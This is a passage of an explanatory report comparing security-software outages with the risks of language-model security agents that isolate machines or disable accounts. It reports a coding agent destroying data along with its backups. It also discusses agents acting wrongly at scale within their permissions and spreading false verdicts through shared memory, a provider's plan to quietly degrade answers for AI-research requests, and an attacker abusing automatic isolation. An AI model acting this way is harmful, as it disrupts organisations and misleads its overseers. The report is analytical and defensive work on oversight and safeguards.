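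According to Cloudflare's (2025) report on this outage, engineers turned the tool off with a "killswitch", a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. They had used it several times before, but never on a rule that ran other rules. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule but then looked for the results the rule would have produced. There were none, so the proxy returned errors to visitors. The bug had been in the code for many years, but earlier uses of the killswitch had succeeded without triggering it, just as CrowdStrike's earlier rules had worked without triggering the bug in its software. The new proxy did not contain the bug.

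The failure affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. Staff received alerts and declared an incident within three minutes, and service returned after 25 minutes. After the November outage, Cloudflare had told customers it would stop single updates from spreading so widely, but it had not finished that work.

### SentinelOne and Google Cloud

CrowdStrike's competitor SentinelOne lost most of its cloud services on 29 May 2025, while it was replacing its network management system. The old system was still running, and when someone created a new account, it automatically compared the network's current settings with its own records. SentinelOne (2025) reports that a flaw in the comparison led the system to treat the settings as wrong. It then overwrote them with the empty table of routes it had on record. Without routes, the company's services could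 not reach one another.

Monitoring raised the alarm after 13 minutes, and engineers found the missing routes 37 minutes later. Restoring the routes took until 20:05 UTC, almost six and a half hours after the deletion, partly because staff had to restore some by hand. Customers' computers remained protected throughout because SentinelOne's software can detect and block attacks without contacting the cloud. But security teams could not log in to see alerts or manage responses, and SentinelOne's own analysts could not see the systems they monitor for some customers.

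SentinelOne's failure matches the five features least closely, because a flawed program deleted settings it had the authority to change and no data file went out to customers. Still, a simple check that refused to replace a working table with an empty one would probably have prevented the outage.

Google Cloud failed in a similar way two weeks later, on 12 June. The fault was in Service Control, which is not a security product but checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google had released code for new quota checks region by region from 29 May, but the code did not run until a policy update containing blank fields reached every region within seconds. Unlike CrowdStrike's sensor, the new code did not check for a null pointer, so Service Control tried to use a missing value and crashed repeatedly.

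According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers were investigating within two minutes, knew the cause within ten and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. Recovery in one large region still took up to 2 hours 40 minutes, because all the restarting programs contacted the same database at once and overloaded it. Google's status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

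Like CrowdStrike, Google's engineers had rolled out the code in stages but not the data. This is therefore a general weakness of large automated services, not one specific to security companies.

### Failures in 2026

On 30 April 2026, an update to Microsoft Defender began flagging two root certificates from DigiCert as a Trojan. Computers use root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust, and DigiCert is a company that vouches for a large number of websites. The detection was connected with a real security incident at DigiCert earlier that month, according to Notebookcheck, but it matched the genuine certificates by mistake.

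According to *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert root certificates as malware*, a notice on an Azerbaijani government cybersecurity site, Defender quarantined the certificates as part of its normal procedure. Without them, computers could reject legitimate websites and software. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that IT teams had to work out whether the alert was a break-in or a false alarm. Some administrators believed it and reinstalled Windows. A later Defender update restored the certificates automatically, so repair was much easier than in the McAfee case, where the computers had lost their network connections.

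Microsoft's cloud services made similar mistakes that year. From 5 February, Exchange Online quarantined legitimate emails because it wrongly marked links in them as phishing, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026). On 2 September, Defender blocked Google search links for Office 365 customers for about seven and a half hours, as TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged Google search links* reports.

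In August 2026, administrators reported that Defender's main scanning process was crashing on several of their computers. CyberInsider describes reports linking the crashes to certain combinations of program version and detection-data version. This resembles the July 2024 failure, but the cause is unconfirmed. The scanning process runs in user mode, and administrators reported crashes of the antivirus program, not of whole machines.

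### How the cases compare

| Failure | Data set it off | Spread quickly | Privileged position | Hidden bug | Slow repair | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, kernel | Yes | Yes, by hand | Crash |
| McAfee, April 2010 | Yes | Yes, though many machines were not vulnerable | Yes, could remove system files | No | Yes, by hand | Misjudgement |
| Sophos, September 2012 | Yes | Yes, though default settings limited it | Yes, could delete programs | Partly | Yes, updaters broken | Misjudgement |
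| Webroot, April 2017 | Yes | Yes, within 13 minutes | Yes, could quarantine system files | None reported | Yes, days | Misjudgement |
| SentinelOne, May 2025 | Partly | Yes, all regions | Yes, controlled the network | Yes | Partly, over six hours | Misjudgement |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Yes | Yes, within seconds | Yes, checked every request | Yes | No, 40 minutes in most regions | Crash |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Yes | Yes, within minutes | Yes, handled all traffic | Yes | Partly, about three hours | Both |
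| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Yes | Yes, within seconds | Yes, handled all traffic | Yes | No, 25 minutes | Crash |
| Microsoft Defender, April 2026 | Yes | Probably | Yes, could remove certificates | Not known | Mostly automatic | Misjudgement |

Nearly every case involved quick updates and a privileged position, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because security products also have both when nothing goes wrong. The cases do show that a company can cause a large failure without releasing new code.

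Hidden bugs mostly cause crashes rather than wrong decisions such as false detections. Data can crash a program only if the program handles it wrongly, but a program that works correctly can still produce a false detection if its rule is bad. SentinelOne's failure is an exception, because a long-standing flaw caused its system to make a wrong decision.

The speed of repair depended more on whether the company could still reach the damaged systems than on how quickly it found the fault. Webroot stopped its bad rule in minutes but spent days on repairs, while Cloudflare took over two hours to find its bad file and then restored most traffic in less than another hour. Cloudflare and Google were repairing their own servers. McAfee's customers had lost their network connections, and some of Sophos's had lost the program that installs updates.

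The July 2024 outage is therefore a good example of how a fault spreads through security software, though its consequences were less typical. It combined a hidden bug, a crash of the whole machine and repair by hand, and none of the other failures had all three.

### Failures without a post-mortem

The table cannot show how common such failures are, because companies publish detailed accounts mainly when a failure is too large to ignore. In November 2025 Defender raised false alarms about svchost.exe, the same file that McAfee's product had mistaken for malware 15 years earlier. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025), a notice to the Canadian university's staff and students, mentions repeated alerts and webcams that may have stopped working. A less cautious response to the same false detection might have caused a failure like McAfee's,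 but the harm was small, so the episode attracted little attention.

Jones reports in *Microsoft Defender causes 'mass confusion' after legitimate apps trigger ransomware alerts* that when an earlier Defender update mistook legitimate applications for ransomware, Microsoft's public channels were silent at first and administrators largely had to investigate the problem themselves. Small errors of this kind are routine, and AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test March 2017* states that "no product is immune from false positives".

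Successful precautions are even harder to find in the public record. If a company tries a bad rule on a small "canary" group of machines and withdraws it an hour later, it has little reason to tell anyone. The record therefore overstates the share of bad updates that reach the whole fleet, and it can't be used to estimate how often staged rollouts work.

### Why misjudgement is the closer precedent for agents

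The July 2024 outage was a crash, and engineers have fairly definite remedies for crashes. Cloudflare and Google both plan to make more of their software "fail open", so that if a check breaks, the software lets requests through unchecked instead of rejecting them. Cloudflare's software may also go back to the last configuration that worked. These remedies weaken security, since an attack could pass while the check is broken, but a crash at least gives the software a clear signal that something is wrong.

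Security software can misjudge what is harmful without crashing. Webroot's product was running normally and following a valid instruction when it quarantined good programs. A monitor that checked only for crashed or unresponsive machines would have detected McAfee's error, which took computers offline, but could easily have missed Webroot's error or the removal of the DigiCert certificates.

A language-model security agent mostly judges whether alerts reflect real attacks, and it may then block a program, disable an account or disconnect a computer. If it mistakes a legitimate account for an intruder's, its command to disable the account will work just as it would against a real intruder. Agents can also crash, but a crashed agent cannot disable anyone's account. The antivirus errors are therefore a better guide than the CrowdStrike crash to what a faulty agent might do.

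SentinelOne's outage may be the closest precedent, even though no language model was involved. An automated system compared the state it found with the expected state, reached a wrong result and made a destructive change without human approval. The DigiCert case shows another danger, that people also act on false verdicts. The administrators who reinstalled Windows did more damage to their machines than Defender had.

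Some of the antivirus companies' remedies should also work for agents. After 2010 McAfee planned to list critical system files that its product must never remove, and Sophos's recoverable quarantine made wrong decisions easier to reverse. Both remedies limit the harm when the software judges wrongly. An agent's judgement may be harder to correct than an antivirus product's. An antivirus company can usually find the bad rule and replace it, but a language model's decision depends on its training, its instructions and the details of the case, so there may be no single rule to fix.

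## What can language-model security agents do without kernel privilege?

A language-model security agent usually runs in a vendor's cloud, so a bug in it is unlikely to crash a customer's computers. But the agent can send commands to other security products, which can cut a computer off from the network or lock someone out of their account. The harm from a wrong verdict depends largely on which commands the agent can send without a person's approval.

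### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a laptop in a finance department runs an encoded command at 2 a.m. in PowerShell, a Windows tool for scripts and typed commands. Administrators sometimes encode commands for harmless reasons, but attackers also do it to hide what they are doing. The laptop's endpoint security software raises an alert that names the machine, the user and the program.

In a language-model agent, a program called a harness passes the alert to the model, along with instructions and a list of tools, so the alert doesn't have to wait for an analyst. The model only produces text, so when it needs more information, it writes a request to use a tool, such as a search of the company's logs. The harness runs the search and gives the model the result, and the cycle repeats until the model reaches a verdict.

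According to Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead*, Google's agent, for example, can decode the hidden command and reconstruct the process tree, a record of which program started which. In this case the tree might show that a Word document started PowerShell, which would be a bad sign, or that the company's own software installer did. The agent then decides whether the evidence justifies escalating the alert to a person. According to CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* (security operations centre, the team that handles alerts), the company's triage agent gives a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation.

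The verdict has no effect on the laptop until something acts on it. Often this is a workflow, a set of rules the customer's security team has written for responding to each kind of verdict. A workflow might isolate any machine that the agent judges compromised with more than 90% confidence. It sends the command through the endpoint product's API, and the endpoint software on the laptop then blocks the laptop's network connections. CrowdStrike lists containing a system among the actions customers can automate using its agent's findings.

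*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a sample set of instructions for automated responses, adds checks before and after isolating a machine. The agent first confirms that the endpoint software is responding and that the machine is not on a list of critical servers. If the machine is labeled "Production" or "High Value Asset", an analyst must approve the isolation. Afterwards, the agent checks in the endpoint product that the isolation worked and tries a test connection, which should fail.

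The agent needs no kernel privilege for any of this, because the endpoint software that carries out its commands already has it.

### What CrowdStrike's agents may do

CrowdStrike calls its family of security agents Charlotte AI. By default, the ready-made agents only provide information, summaries and recommendations. An authorised member of the customer's security team has to configure and approve any action that affects the customer's systems. In September 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that customers can set the autonomy of each workflow anywhere from human approval to "fully autonomous execution".

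In an earlier announcement, CrowdStrike called this arrangement "bounded autonomy" and promised predictable actions "without risk of overreach". That promises too much, because limits set in advance can determine which actions an agent takes but can't ensure that it takes them only against real attackers.

CrowdStrike says its triage agent agrees with the company's own expert analysts more than 98% of the time. At that rate, an organisation with 500 alerts a day could expect up to ten disagreements. The figure measures agreement, not correctness, and it doesn't separate false alarms from missed attacks.

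CrowdStrike's analysts also build and run agents for customers, a service that CrowdStrike (2026) introduced in March. The person supervising an agent may therefore work for the vendor. The company advertises investigations up to five times faster. According to a footnote, it compared the agents' average time, 8.5 minutes, with the longest human investigation, 48 minutes, which exaggerates the advantage.

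In September, CrowdStrike (2026) launched SafeMind, which combines an attacking model, Red Tempest, with a defending model, Blue Solano. SiliconANGLE reports that Red Tempest looks for ways to attack a digital twin, a simulated copy of a customer's environment, and Blue Solano fixes the weaknesses Red Tempest finds. Blue Solano also writes detection rules and tests them on data from the simulated attacks and on clean data. According to *September 2026 Summaries* (2026) from Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, Blue Solano produces a tested rule in under six minutes.

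CrowdStrike says in its launch announcement that SafeMind's harnesses can "autonomously act on risk", but doesn't specify there which actions they can take on a customer's real systems or which need approval. The first related service uses Red Tempest to find vulnerabilities, a much more limited job than responding to attacks. CrowdStrike also claims a 29% higher detection rate than leading models, but the figure comes from its own evaluations. Montenegro writes that the real test will be whether SafeMind produces autonomous results in production or only assists people.

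### Microsoft, Google and a smaller vendor

Microsoft's newest security agents mostly advise. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on the company's Defender blog, describes one agent that decides whether phishing, identity and cloud alerts are real threats, and another that searches large amounts of security data for hidden threats. Both explain their reasoning, but the post doesn't describe either agent responding to a threat itself. It reports that the earlier phishing version identified 6.5 times as many malicious alerts as analysts working alone, but doesn't report how many harmless messages it misjudged.

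Microsoft had already automated the response separately. The company says that since 2023 its automatic attack disruption feature has isolated machines, disabled compromised accounts and blocked internet addresses without waiting for a person, within limits set by policy. Language-model agents add a new way of deciding when to use these powers.

Google made its Triage and Investigation agent generally available in 2026. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) reports that the agent has investigated over 5 million alerts and does in 60 seconds what typically takes an analyst 30 minutes. It gives no error rate, and TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* also points out the missing metrics.

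Customers can use Google's agent in automated workflows, a feature Google Cloud describes as a preview. The agent gathers evidence and reaches a verdict, and a fixed playbook determines the response. Ramsey and Chakravarty say analysts keep "absolute control" of critical, high-impact actions, but they don't list those actions.

Google's descriptions of human control also differ. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* says that people remain in the loop for final decisions. But TechRadar's *An AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans* reports that deSouza, a Google executive, described a move beyond human-in-the-loop defence to an "AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans". Someone overseeing a large group of agents may learn only afterwards of a bad action that they could have stopped if they had to approve each decision.

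UnderDefense (2026), a smaller security company, advises automating the steps of isolating machines and revoking the tokens that keep users logged in, while senior analysts handle novel decisions. The company treats isolation as routine, which it is for most laptops, but isolating a hospital's main database server could do as much harm as an attack.

| Product or advice | What it can do | When a person must approve |
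|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike Charlotte AI | Give verdicts; isolate machines or take other actions that a customer connects | Customer decides for each workflow |
| CrowdStrike SafeMind | Simulate attacks, fix weaknesses, write and test detection rules | Launch announcement gives no rule |
| Microsoft triage and analyst agents | Give verdicts and findings | People decide on the response |
| Microsoft automatic attack disruption | Isolate machines, disable accounts, block addresses | No approval of each action; policy sets the limits |
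| Google Triage and Investigation agent | Give verdicts; with playbooks, help close alerts and contain attacks | "High-impact" actions, which Google does not list |
| UnderDefense's advice | Isolate machines, revoke tokens | Novel decisions |

Customers may allow agents to do less than the products permit. Sacra's *Avoiding Incorrect Decisions in SOC Automation* summarises an interview with the security chief of a Fortune 500 company, who described incorrect decisions as "the primary concern". That company starts its agents on small tasks, such as removing duplicate alerts and closing obvious false alarms. Even these tasks carry some risk, because an agent that wrongly closes an alert can leave an intruder undisturbed.

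### How an agent's authority differs from kernel privilege

A language-model security agent without kernel privilege has a short list of commands. It might be able to isolate a machine, stop a program, disable an account or block an internet address, but it can't overwrite the kernel's memory. A kernel driver has almost unlimited power over the machine it runs on, but an agent can direct its commands at any machine or account that its permissions cover. A single wrong conclusion can therefore lead an agent to disrupt thousands of machines, even if no faulty file reaches them.

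Some commands are also becoming broader. Microsoft (2026) announced in August that, from mid-October, security teams would be able to disable all of a person's supported linked accounts from a single workflow. This helps when an intruder has stolen that person's password. But if the team or its software suspects the wrong person, the same command can lock that person out of many systems at once.

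A customer can restrict an agent much more precisely than a kernel driver. Windows cannot guarantee that a driver allowed to monitor files will never crash the machine. With an agent, a customer can allow it to read logs but not isolate any machines, or to isolate laptops but not servers. If the endpoint product enforces these limits, it will refuse a forbidden command whatever the language model writes. CrowdStrike and the chip company NVIDIA adopted this principle in a reference design for securing AI agents. Plushcap summarises the principle as using independent controls instead of trusting agents to police themselves.

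Permissions still don't stop an agent from using an allowed command when it shouldn't. If an agent is allowed to isolate laptops, the endpoint product will isolate whichever laptops the agent names. Montenegro suggests that the greater risk may be an agent "doing real damage through actions it was, on paper, allowed to take".

Attackers may be able to exploit that authority too, without needing to break into the kernel. In May 2026 Microsoft was previewing automatic device isolation as part of attack disruption. A paper from the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, warned that in certain conditions an attacker could use the feature to disable all user accounts, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

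### A wrong verdict across 20,000 machines

An example with invented numbers shows what a misjudgement could do. A company has 20,000 machines, and its IT department uses a remote-administration tool to install software and fix problems. Attackers also use such tools to run commands on many computers, so an agent has some reason to be suspicious of the tool. The company lets its agent isolate machines and disable accounts without approval.

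The agent investigates an alert about the tool and wrongly decides that an intruder is using it. It searches the logs to see how far the intruder has got and finds that the tool has run on 6,000 machines that week, including 200 servers, under 15 accounts. The agent isolates all the machines and disables all the accounts.

Nothing crashes, and Windows keeps running on every machine. But much of the company stops working:

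- Staff computers: 5,800 of them can no longer reach email, shared files or the web.
- Servers: 200 are still running, but other machines can't reach them. If one holds customer bookings, the booking system fails for the whole company, including the 14,000 machines that the agent left alone.
- IT staff: 12 of the disabled accounts belong to administrators, who can't log in to investigate or reverse the isolation.
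- Automatic jobs: the other three accounts belong to programs, including the one that makes nightly backups.

A monitor that looks for crashed machines would report no problem. The security team's screen would show 6,000 successful isolations, just as it would if the agent had stopped a real attack. The company might first learn of the mistake when staff called the help desk.

The checks in *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* would prevent only part of this. Suppose that 20 of the 200 servers are on the list of machines never to isolate, 150 have a label that requires approval, and 30 have no label because the records are out of date. The agent would leave the 20 alone and ask about the 150, but it would still isolate 5,830 machines, including the 30 unlabeled servers. The checks apply to one machine at a time, so they wouldn't reveal that the agent was isolating more than a quarter of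 the company's machines.

Requiring the analyst's approval might not protect the 150 labelled servers either. The analyst would probably see the agent's explanation beside each request, and a plausible explanation can mislead people, as Defender's false alarm about the DigiCert certificates did.

A limit on the total would help more. For example, the agent could need approval to isolate more than 50 machines in an hour. This could slow its response to ransomware that really was spreading through thousands of machines, so the company would need someone available to lift the limit quickly.

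A human analyst could also mistake the tool for malware, but would probably have doubts long before reaching the 6,000th machine. The security company Mitiga says that people make a handful of mistakes per shift, usually independent ones, while an agent can make the same mistake "ten thousand times in a minute". Mitiga gives no measurements, but an agent that can act without approval is faster than a person.

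### The language model inside the Falcon sensor

Most of these agents work from the cloud, but CrowdStrike now also ships a small language model inside the Falcon sensor. Montenegro reports that the model comes with sensor version 8.10 and runs on the computer's neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed to run AI models using little power.

The model's known use is to recognise sensitive data. In SiliconANGLE's *Security moves below the operating system* (2026), an Intel executive said that Falcon Data Security, a CrowdStrike product that prevents data leaks, contains the company's first AI model to run on an Intel NPU. This is almost certainly the model Montenegro describes. According to Plushcap, it can classify passwords, documents, chat messages, medical records and the text that employees type into AI assistants. Older products look for fixed patterns, such as the format of a card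 number, while a language model can also use the surrounding text.

To make the model small enough for a laptop, CrowdStrike trained a large model and then used distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the large one's answers. The small model has under 5% as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and CrowdStrike says it classifies data about as well. Running it on the computer also avoids sending private documents to the cloud.

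Falcon Data Security enforces policies that block leaks as employees use AI assistants, browsers and other applications, according to a March announcement by CrowdStrike (2026). It can also block risky data from leaving the computer, according to another CrowdStrike announcement. The model classifies the data, and the customer's policy determines what happens to each class. A strict policy could therefore stop staff from sending harmless documents that the model mistook for medical records, and a real medical record could leak if the model failed to recognise it.

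CrowdStrike does not describe this model as having the power to isolate a machine, disable an account or decide whether a program is malicious. The model probably runs outside the kernel, because CrowdStrike runs it with ONNX Runtime and OpenVINO, which are made for ordinary user-mode programs. The language model and the kernel driver are now part of the same product, but that doesn't give the model the driver's privileges.

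The model's place in the sensor may also affect how it is updated. In 2024 CrowdStrike classed the AI models on its sensors as Sensor Content, and it released the new model with version 8.10, which is consistent with that policy. If the policy still applies, updates to the model go through the slower, staged release process rather than the one used for channel file 291.

Language models can also influence sensors from outside, by writing detection rules. SafeMind's rule-writing sub-agent is based on one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. If CrowdStrike sends such rules to its sensors, a model will do the job of the analyst who wrote the July 2024 rules. Its tests against attacks and clean data could catch faults that the Content Validator missed in 2024, if they run each rule in the same sensor code that customers have.

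Google is previewing an agent that writes rules too. Ramsey and Chakravarty say it simulated a recent attack on Axios, widely used open-source software, and found that Google's existing rules detected the middle of the attack but missed the beginning and end. Google's staff then used the results to write new rules. These rules search security logs rather than running in the Windows kernel, so a bad one is more likely to cause false alarms or missed attacks than a crash.

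### Has an agent's response caused an outage?

As of early December 2026, no outage caused by a language-model security agent's own response seems to be widely known. A failure on the scale of July 2024 would have been hard to hide, so agents have probably not caused one. Smaller failures could easily have gone unreported. A company whose agent wrongly isolated 50 laptops would have little reason to announce it, and its staff might have blamed the network.

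The lack of known outages caused by autonomous agents is also weak evidence that they are safe, because many may have had little chance to cause one. Charlotte AI doesn't respond automatically by default, and Google's automated containment was still a preview in June. The vendors don't say how many customers let agents act without approval.

An older kind of automation has already caused a small failure of this type. AT&T Cybersecurity's *Stories from the SOC* describes how SentinelOne's software misclassified a customer's process-automation program as malware and stopped it. The program was critical to the business and had been running on the same server for several months. The customer reported the problem the next morning, after the working day had begun. As in the larger example above, the security software carried out its response correctly but against the wrong target.

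AI agents have also done serious damage in other kinds of work, with ordinary access to a company's systems. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* describes one case, in which a coding agent caused the damage and the backups were on the same storage volume as the original data. ServiceNow blames the lack of any system that monitored the agent, the infrastructure and the programming interface together. It sells software for managing AI agents, so it has an interest in that diagnosis.

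## Could one bad change reach every agent at once?

An agent that misjudges an alert can disrupt one company. A failure on the scale of July 2024 would require many companies' agents to fail at the same time, which could happen if they all depend on something that a single change can alter. CrowdStrike's sensors shared a channel file, and language-model agents share several dependencies, most of them on computers that the customer doesn't control.

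### What the agents share

An agent's verdict on an alert depends on six things that other agents may also use:

- Model weights: the model's parameters, which determine how it responds to text.
- Instructions: the vendor's text telling the model what its job is and how to weigh evidence.
- Tool definitions: descriptions of the tools the model can use and the inputs each one accepts.
- Safety filters: separate, usually smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous.
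- Shared memory: a store of what agents have learned in earlier investigations.
- Hosting service: the computers and software that run the model and pass requests to it.

The table shows the usual arrangements for agents that run in a vendor's cloud. Vendors rarely publish timings, so the last column is based on how such systems generally work.

| Shared part | Who changes it | Can customers delay the change? | When it takes effect |
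|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Model provider; the security vendor often picks the version | Sometimes, by staying on an older version until the provider retires it | First request after the switch |
| Instructions | Security vendor | Only for agents they build themselves, as a rule | Next investigation |
| Tool definitions | Whoever runs the tool, often the security vendor | Only for tools they run | When the agent next loads them |
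| Safety filters | Model provider | Generally not | Next request |
| Shared memory | Agents and analysts, as they work | No delay setting announced for CrowdStrike's | When another agent reads the new entry |
| Hosting service | Model provider, cloud company or security vendor | Generally not | Seconds to minutes |

A small change to a tool definition can alter what an agent does, even if its model and instructions stay the same. Suppose a tool for isolating machines has a "scope" setting, and the vendor changes the default from one machine to the machine's whole group. An agent that always left the setting blank would start isolating whole groups.

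The data that agents read has a similar weakness. CrowdStrike (2026) warns that one dropped field or format change can break a detection "without anyone noticing", and that the risk compounds when agents act on data automatically. Its remedy is a set of ready-made data pipelines that it tests and maintains, starting with data from the security companies Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. This should prevent many mistakes by individual customers, but it makes them depend on the same pipelines.

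### A change with nothing to deliver

The July 2024 file had to reach each machine, so computers that were switched off were not affected. An agent that uses a hosted model sends text to the provider's servers and receives text back, so the provider can change the model without sending the customer a file. The change affects every later request. A company that paused its agents during the change would still get the new version when it restarted them, and would have no file to inspect, hold back or compare with the previous day's.

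The provider can also reverse the change centrally. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offers models from several companies, and on 17 June 2026 most of its advanced chat models became unavailable in every region for 69 minutes. According to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026), the cause was a configuration change that GitHub's production system treated as invalid. GitHub reversed the change and the models came back automatically. CrowdStrike withdrew its file almost as quickly in 2024, but that did little for the machines that had already crashed.

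GitHub plans remedies similar to CrowdStrike's. It is working to release configuration changes gradually, check them more strictly, and reverse them automatically if the number of available models suddenly drops.

A provider can also change safety filters centrally. Anthropic withdrew its Claude Fable 5 model on the orders of the US government, then restored it on 1 July 2026 with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks one known technique for getting around the model's safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has also retrained its biology filter, which it expects to block many fewer harmless requests than before.

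A stricter filter could affect security agents more than most software, because they spend much of their time examining malicious code. Fable 5's filters deliberately block ambiguous requests, such as finding vulnerabilities, which either a defender or an attacker might make. When a request is blocked, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The model behind an agent could therefore change partway through an investigation.

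Providers don't always plan to tell users about such limits. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its policy was to make the model less effective at requests about developing advanced language models, without notifying the user. After an outcry, the company agreed to make the limit visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). The policy didn't concern security work, but a provider could limit a model in the same way for other tasks, and customers might notice only that its answers had got worse.

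### CrowdStrike's shared context layer

A shared memory can spread an error without anyone changing the software. In September 2026, CrowdStrike announced a "shared context layer" for its Charlotte AI agents, describing it as "a persistent memory across every agent, investigation, and tenant". A tenant is usually one customer's separate area within a shared cloud service, so the phrase suggests that one customer's agents might learn directly from another's.

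In a more detailed post the same day, CrowdStrike described what the memory collects as "unique to that organization" and accessible to all of that customer's agents. This description is probably correct. If so, a wrong entry could mislead all of one customer's agents but would not pass directly to other customers.

Suppose an intruder is stealing files from a server in a company's accounts department by sending them to an unfamiliar address every night. An agent investigates, wrongly decides that the address belongs to a new backup service, and records it as harmless. A week later, a second agent investigating a strange login on the same server finds the record and treats the nightly traffic as explained. A third agent notices that the transfers are growing but closes the alert because of the same record. An analyst reviewing the case would see three agents in agreement, although only the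 first had examined the address.

The opposite mistake could spread the same way. If an agent mistook the company's own remote-administration tool for an attacker's, it could pass that belief on to every later agent.

Nobody has reported a failure like this in CrowdStrike's product. The possibility is an inference from the company's description of the memory, including its promise that "What one agent learns, they all know." There is a little evidence for the general mechanism. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes a study in which the same scam targeted two agents. Each judged it to be fake, but they then treated their agreement as confirmation instead of checking independently. They were right, so the case shows false reassurance rather than harm.

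Shared memory also has benefits. An agent that knows when a server makes its backups should raise fewer false alarms, and analysts' corrections go into the same memory, so they can spread as easily as mistakes. Human security teams also keep shared notes, some of them wrong. But a person may forget to check the notes or doubt them, whereas CrowdStrike designed its agents to build on each other's findings and reach a single verdict.

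CrowdStrike has announced that the agents show their reasoning and justify their verdicts, in addition to the approval settings for each workflow. Investigations using the shared memory were still in public preview in September. In its two announcements, CrowdStrike doesn't mention expiry dates for entries, a record of which agent wrote each one, or a way to withdraw an entry and reopen the cases that relied on it. The product may have these features. The last would be especially useful, because deleting a false entry doesn't correct the verdicts already based on it.

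CrowdStrike also describes "global" learning, in which its agents draw on millions of detections from around the world and on the incidents that its Falcon Complete analysts handle for customers. The company doesn't explain whether these lessons reach the agents through retraining, new instructions or something else. A mistaken lesson could reach every customer this way. Expert analysts help produce the lessons, which makes an obvious error less likely than in a memory that agents update themselves.

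### Do rival vendors depend on the same models?

A company might buy agents from two security vendors so that one vendor's mistake can't affect every agent. But if both vendors use the same language model, a bad change to that model could still affect all of them.

Trout and colleagues write that three model providers account for "over 80% of deployments", so a defect at one would affect thousands of insured companies at the same time. They class losses caused by failures at model providers as currently uninsurable and advise insurers to consider excluding them.

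Their figure comes from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm. According to Aigazine, Menlo estimated at the end of 2025, from a survey of about 500 American executives, that Anthropic had 40% of enterprise use, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a total of 88%. A few months earlier, Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) had put the three at 77%. TechBriefly (2025) points out that the earlier estimate used a survey of only 150 technical decision-makers, and that Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic, the leader in both rankings.

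Langfuse (2025), which makes tools for developers of language-model applications, found a similar total but a very different ranking. It put OpenAI's share in September 2025 at 55.3%, Google's at 13.1% and Anthropic's at 7.3%, or about 76% together. The share of all other providers had risen from 10% to 24.3% in a year. The sources suggest that the three companies had roughly three quarters to nine tenths of the market in 2025. None of these figures is specific to security products.

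A bad change at one provider would also reach less of the market than the combined share, because it would affect only that provider's customers, at most 40% of the market on Menlo's figures or 55% on Langfuse's. Dependence on the largest provider has also been falling. OpenAI had 50% of the market at the end of 2023, according to Menlo, and 82.7% in October 2024, according to Langfuse. The combined share matters more for causes that could affect all three providers at once, such as a government order.

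Tracing security products to their models gives a mixed picture. CrowdStrike alone uses or supports models from several sources:

- OpenAI: CrowdStrike (2026) is bringing GPT-5.6 Cyber to the Falcon platform, starting with a service that assesses customers' exposure to AI-related risks.
- OpenAI or Anthropic: customers who build their own agents can connect models they already license from either company.
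- NVIDIA: CrowdStrike uses NVIDIA's Nemotron in a product called Falcon IQ, as well as in SafeMind.
- CrowdStrike: SafeMind also includes the company's own specialised models, a strategy that Montenegro calls defensible.

Microsoft built the first version of its Security Copilot, in 2023, on OpenAI's GPT-4, so a customer that bought agents from both Microsoft and CrowdStrike for variety could find that both use OpenAI models. Google develops its own Gemini models, and its security agent presumably uses one of them. CrowdStrike's own models make it less dependent on the large providers, but customers who use them would still share a model.

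### Why a larger fleet doesn't dilute a shared fault

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers, study this problem mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They treat a bad update as a common shock, one event that affects the whole fleet at once. They measure the fleet's risk by its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. If every agent uses the same model, adding more agents can't reduce the expected shortfall below a certain level.

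As an invented example, suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing independently on any day. About ten fail on a typical day, and more than 25 almost never do. Now add a daily chance of one in 1,000 that a bad change to their shared model makes them all fail. The average rises from ten failures a day to about 11, but roughly once every three years all 1,000 agents fail together. With a million agents, the shared failure would be just as frequent and would still affect all of them.

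If the 1,000 agents are split equally between two models with unrelated faults, half the agents fail together about every 16 months, but both halves fail on the same day only about once in a million days. The average number of failures stays the same, so the split is worthwhile if losing all the agents at once is much worse than losing half of them twice. This is likely for hospitals or emergency services that cover for each other.

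Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove the shared risk, and that the remedy is to limit in advance how much depends on any one model. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative. Their conclusion is strongest for irreversible harm. If an agent wrongly isolates a laptop, someone can reconnect it, so good monitoring would still reduce the damage.

### How customers can avoid a shared change

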